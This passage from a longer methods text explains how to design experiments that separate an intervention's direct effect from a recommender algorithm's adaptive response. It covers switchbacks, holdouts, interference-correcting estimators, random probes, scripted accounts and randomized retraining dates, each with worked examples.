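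A live test can rank two models in the wrong order if they receive different inputs. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which chatbot users try a harder task after an excellent answer. The old and new models both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones, compared with 30% for the old model. Because the new model gives better first answers, its users make more difficult second requests, and it succeeds on only 72% of them overall, compared with 83% for the old model. On the old model's mix of requests, the new model would have succeeded on 88%. The live difference of −11 points therefore combines a 4-point improvement with a 16-point loss from harder requests (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding).

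Li also gives a condition under which the two comparisons must agree. Roughly, the improvement on common inputs must exceed the shift in the inputs multiplied by how much the new model's performance varies across inputs. Here the share of difficult requests rises by 78 points, and the new model's success rates on difficult and other requests differ by 20 points. The shift can therefore lower its overall success rate by up to 16 points, far more than the 4-point improvement on common inputs.

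### Switchback tests

Some systems can't be divided into independent groups. If a ride-hailing company gives a new pricing algorithm to half of its drivers, those drivers compete with the other half for the same passengers. A switchback test instead switches the whole city between the old and new algorithms at random times. This design also suits a service that can run only one version of its model at a time.

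Effects of an earlier condition can carry over into the next one. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, work out the best schedule when carryover lasts m periods. The operator tosses a fair coin to choose the condition for each block. Blocks last m periods, except the first and last, which last 2m. With 12 periods and a carryover of 2, the blocks are periods 1–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–12. The analysis uses a period only if the same condition also applied in the previous m periods, and weights it by the inverse of the probability of getting that condition in all m + 1 periods.

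Tossing the coin more often gives more independent assignments but fewer usable periods. In simulations with 120 periods and a carryover of 2, tossing it every period made the variance about 30% larger than under the best schedule. Misjudging the carryover matters more. These simulated results have a true effect of 3:

| Assumed carryover | Average estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 2.0 | 4.0 |
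| 2 periods (correct) | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 periods | 3.0 | 11.9 |

Assuming too short a carryover gives a precise estimate of the wrong number, while assuming too long a one only costs precision.

If the algorithm learns, the effect that a switchback measures depends on the length of the blocks. When the service turns the reminder on or off every few hours but retrains the policy once a day, the policy learns from a mixture of both conditions and is nearly the same in each. The test then measures the reminder's effect under this mixed policy, somewhere between −5 and −3 in the example. If each block lasts long enough for the policy to relearn, the test measures the total effect, but the carryover now includes the policy learned in the previous block.

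A policy can take a very long time to relearn. In the sleep-reminder experiment, Luo and colleagues still found an effect on night use eight weeks after the campaign. With an eight-week carryover, a 48-week test allows only four coin tosses. Four tosses give 16 possible schedules, so an exact test can't give a p-value below 1/16, or about 6%, even with hundreds of millions of users.

The operator could shorten the carryover by keeping two copies of the algorithm, one used and trained only while the reminder is on and the other only while it is off. Each switch would then immediately restore the policy learned under that condition, although people's habits would still carry over. Once both copies had learned, the operator could switch the reminder and the copy independently to observe all four combinations. This extension is an inference from the two designs, and no published test appears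 to have used it.

*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) shows how little information a large switchback can contain. In its example, a ride-hailing company tests fares of $2 and $2.20 a mile on 20,000 requests but assigns fares in blocks of 1,000, so it has only 20 independent assignments. The paper also gives a way to check the assumed length of carryover. The analyst tests whether effects last beyond a short horizon, then tries longer horizons until the test detects no effect beyond one. The longest horizon beyond which the test did detect an effect is a lower bound on how long carryover lasts, but with a small experiment the analyst may stop too early.

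Regions with separate systems can each have their own switchback schedule, which multiplies the number of random assignments. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops this design, and *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) rebalances the regions at every period using the outcomes so far. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) randomizes the block lengths. None of these designs helps much if the outcome responds slowly. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) concludes that switchbacks are a poor way to measure effects on video creators or employers who post jobs, because their behaviour changes slowly and the outcomes take days to appear.

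### Post-period tests and long-run holdouts

Google's post-period tests of how people learn to ignore ads, described earlier, give both groups the same version once the treatment ends. Hohnhold and colleagues usually ran the treatment for about three months and compared the groups beforehand to check that they were alike. Users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at a similar rate for ten different changes to the ads.

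They chose this design because the immediate effect of a change can shift with the season or other updates, and these shifts can easily be larger than the learning they wanted to measure. Once both groups have the same version, the immediate effect is gone. However, the design gives no result until the treatment ends.

On a personalized feed, a second lottery can separate people's habits from the algorithm's learning. Suppose the service withdraws the reminder from everyone, then randomly gives half of each group p(0) and the other half p(1). If a month of reminders has also left people with a habit of stopping one minute earlier, the results might be:

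| Previous month | p(0) | p(1) |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 42 | 46 |
| Reminder | 41 | 45 |

The difference down a column is the effect of the habit, −1 minute, and the difference across a row is the effect of the changed policy, +4 minutes. An ordinary post-period test would leave each group on its own policy and measure only the combined effect, 45 − 42 = +3 minutes. The extra lottery requires separate copies of the algorithm, and the service has to run it soon after withdrawing the reminder, before the habit fades. The +4 is the effect of the new policy without the reminder, so the operator still needs the reminder cells to obtain the +6.

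A long-run holdout is a small group that never gets the change, even after a full launch. Facebook's testing platform keeps such a group to measure the cumulative impact of many experiments. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes using this group for a nine-year experiment on how ads affect users' welfare.

Holdouts are easy to misread when one model serves everyone. If 1% of users never get the reminder, they still get a feed that has learned from the other 99%. They watch about 46 minutes and everyone else watches 43, so the reminder appears to cut viewing by 3 minutes. Without the launch, people would have watched 42 minutes, so the launch raised viewing by 1 minute. The holdout measures the reminder's effect when everyone has the retrained feed, which leaves out the effect of the retraining itself.

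Comparing the holdout with a small test run before the launch provides some evidence about the algorithm. The early test measures an effect of about −5 minutes and the holdout about −3, and the 2-minute difference is the interaction. But the same difference could arise if people tired of the reminder, and neither test measures the adaptive response of +6.

To measure the total effect, the holdout needs its own model, trained on its own data. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022), which describes a ranking model for Meta, recommends the related practice of keeping a small holdout of content creators at launch, so that engineers can retrain the model on the holdout's data and notice when the model no longer adds value. If the holdout is too small, a feed algorithm trained on it would have too little data, and its poorer recommendations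 would distort the comparison.

### Estimators for a shared system state

Sometimes the operator can only run an ordinary randomized test, even though one person's treatment affects others through something they share, such as a stock of rooms. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this interference in the analysis instead of the design. It describes the system by its current state, such as the number of free rooms, and assumes that the state and the treatment together determine the probabilities of what happens next.

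An ordinary comparison counts only the immediate outcome of each treatment, while the Differences-in-Q's estimator also counts everything that follows. A later study, *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2023), applies the estimator to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which wanted to know whether high-definition live streams would keep viewers on the app longer. The study illustrates the problem with an ordinary comparison through the example of a viewer who has exactly 30 minutes to spend. This viewer watches an improved video for 20 minutes and an ordinary one for 15, unless time runs out first.

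The viewer has 10 minutes left for the second video if the first is improved, and 15 otherwise. In the ordinary comparison, the improvement appears to add 20 − 15 = 5 minutes of viewing on the first video. (The paper gives 2.5 minutes, but its formula yields 5.) The new estimator compares the total viewing time from each video onwards. From the first video onwards, this is 30 minutes whether or not that video is improved, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

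The correction is usually approximate. Suppose a single rental home is booked by 50% of the guests who find it free, a better photo raises this to 55%, and new guests arrive at the same rate as an occupied home becomes free. Showing the photo to every guest then raises bookings by about 6%. In a test that shows it to half of the guests, the ordinary comparison overstates the increase by about half, because it doesn't account for the later guests who find the home occupied. The new estimator's error is below 2%. In general, if the treatment changes the system's probabilities by a small amount δ, the ordinary comparison's error is proportional to δ and the new estimator's to δ². Unbiased methods exist, but their variance can grow exponentially with the number of possible states.

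ByteDance, Douyin's owner, put the estimator on its experimentation platform. In a large simulation of that platform, the estimator reduced mean squared error by 99% compared with the best existing alternative. *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) extends the approach to decisions about whom to serve first in a queue.

At best, these estimators recover the direct effect of a full launch without interference. They do not measure an algorithm's adaptive response, because they assume that the rules governing the system stay the same during the test. The Douyin version also requires that the treatment not change a video's chance of being shown. In principle, an analyst could treat the model's parameters as part of the state, but on a platform with one shared model, the analyst would then observe only one history of that state.

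*Causal Inference on Stopped Random Walks in Online Advertising* (Yu, 2026) has the same limit. Yu studies tests of reserve prices, the minimum prices at which a platform sells ad space. The test divides users into two groups and splits each advertiser's budget between them, so that spending in one group can't use up money meant for the other. Yu derives a confidence interval for long-term revenue and a formula for the test's length, in which halving the smallest detectable effect requires four times as many days. The theory takes the platform's pricing rule and the advertisers' bidding rules as fixed, and Yu writes, "we do not model the learning problem here".

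### Small random probes

Probes take fewer resources than a crossed design and can run all the time. The operator can randomize the intervention itself at every eligible moment. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) does this with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. At each eligible step, a coin toss determines, for example, whether the agent's proposed action goes to a reviewer or proceeds without review. Earlier interventions may change what the agent does later, but each new toss is still random given everything that has happened before it.

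A video service could randomly decide whether to show a reminder each time someone has watched for 20 minutes after 11 p.m. Comparing the next hour's viewing with and without the reminder would give the effect of one more reminder under the current policy. Repeating the comparison each week would show whether that effect changes, but not whether the change came from viewers or from retraining the algorithm.

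The operator can also randomize some of the algorithm's choices, for example by filling one slot in 100 with a random pick from 50 suitable videos. If people react to these random videos as they did before the reminder but total viewing has changed, the algorithm's choices become a more likely explanation for the change. To check the recommendation rule directly, the operator can run every new version on the same stored viewing histories. Any systematic change in the recommendations then comes from the rule or the available videos.

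The random slots help estimate whether the new choices hold people's attention better than the old ones, using the reweighting described earlier. Like the Bing estimates, this captures only short-term reactions. If a random video gets half as much viewing as a ranked one, the random slots reduce total viewing by about 0.5%. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) presents a method for choosing the probability of each action to measure small differences between policies as precisely as possible. In simulations, this gave more accurate estimates than dividing users equally between the policies.

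Outsiders can use scripted accounts to test a recommender. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) trained automated accounts on the exact viewing histories of real users, drawn from a panel of 87,988 people. One bot then continued along the user's real path while another followed a fixed rule, which separated the recommender's influence from the user's choices. Running identical scripts before and after a platform adds a reminder could similarly show whether its recommendations changed, but not why, since new videos or unrelated updates could have the same effect.

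### Outside measures

Every design above can use an outcome measured outside the app. A study of the reminder might use sleep recorded by a wristband, because someone who closes the app may open another one. In the crossed design, comparing the four cells would then show how the reminder and the retrained feed each affect sleep.

An outside measure alone can't separate the two effects. If a randomized trial found no gain in sleep, the reminder might have failed, or the feed might have offset it. The advantage of an outside measure is that the algorithm can't directly hold it at a target, as it might with watch time. This advantage disappears if the measure becomes an input to the algorithm, as district test scores did when Khan Academy used them to choose students' exercises. Outside measures also tend to be expensive, so the service might collect them only from a random sample in each cell.

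### Update dates as evidence

A direct effect should appear as soon as an intervention starts, while retraining can't have an effect before the next update. If the video service launches its reminder at 11 p.m. and retrains its algorithm at 4 a.m., the algorithm is a plausible cause of a jump in viewing after 4 a.m.

The later change is harder to interpret than the first. The first update contains data from only one night with the reminder, so the policy may adapt gradually over many updates, and people who tire of the reminder would produce a similar curve. *Novelty and Primacy* uses the change in an effect during an ordinary test to estimate how users adjust, but warns that seasonal changes in the effect can distort the estimate. If both groups share one model, an ordinary test also gives them the update on the same day.

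Randomizing the update dates would turn this evidence into an experiment. Suppose a service has 24 regions with separate models and little contact between them. It gives the reminder to 12 regions chosen at random. In each half, six regions chosen at random retrain after two weeks and the other six after four. The service compares them in weeks three and four, when only the early regions have a new policy. With the averages from the earlier example, the results would be:

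| | Already retrained | Still waiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 43 | 34 | +9 |
| No reminder | 42 | 39 | +3 |

Ordinary retraining adds 3 minutes, so the algorithm's response to the reminder adds 9 − 3 = 6 minutes. This assumes that ordinary retraining would add the same number of minutes with and without the reminder. The test keeps the waiting regions on an outdated feed for two extra weeks. Its precision depends mainly on the number of regions, not the number of users.

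This test is an inference from the logic of the other designs, and no published study appears to have randomized update dates for this purpose. The closest work is *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025), which studies medical models that learn from earlier patients and help decide how later ones are treated. When a model is updated once, the method calculates each patient's risk score under the old and new versions, then estimates how the outcome depends on the treatment and both scores. So far, the evidence for it comes from simulations.

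### Choosing a design

The choice depends mostly on how much of the algorithm the operator controls:

| What the operator can do | Suitable design | What it measures | What stays unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model and train separate copies | Crossed design | Direct effect, adaptive response and interaction | What the algorithm learns about each individual; creators' responses |
| Switch only the whole system | Switchback | Effect under a mixed policy with short blocks, total effect with long ones | The split between direct effect and adaptive response |
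| Retrain separate regions on different dates | Randomized update dates | Adaptive response, if ordinary retraining helps equally with and without the intervention | Slow changes after the test window |
| Only randomize users of one shared model | A/B test, probes or holdout | Effect of the intervention under the current policy | Adaptive response and total effect |
| Only observe | Update dates, scripted accounts and outside measures | Whether recommendations or outcomes changed, and when | How much of the change the intervention caused, directly or through the algorithm |
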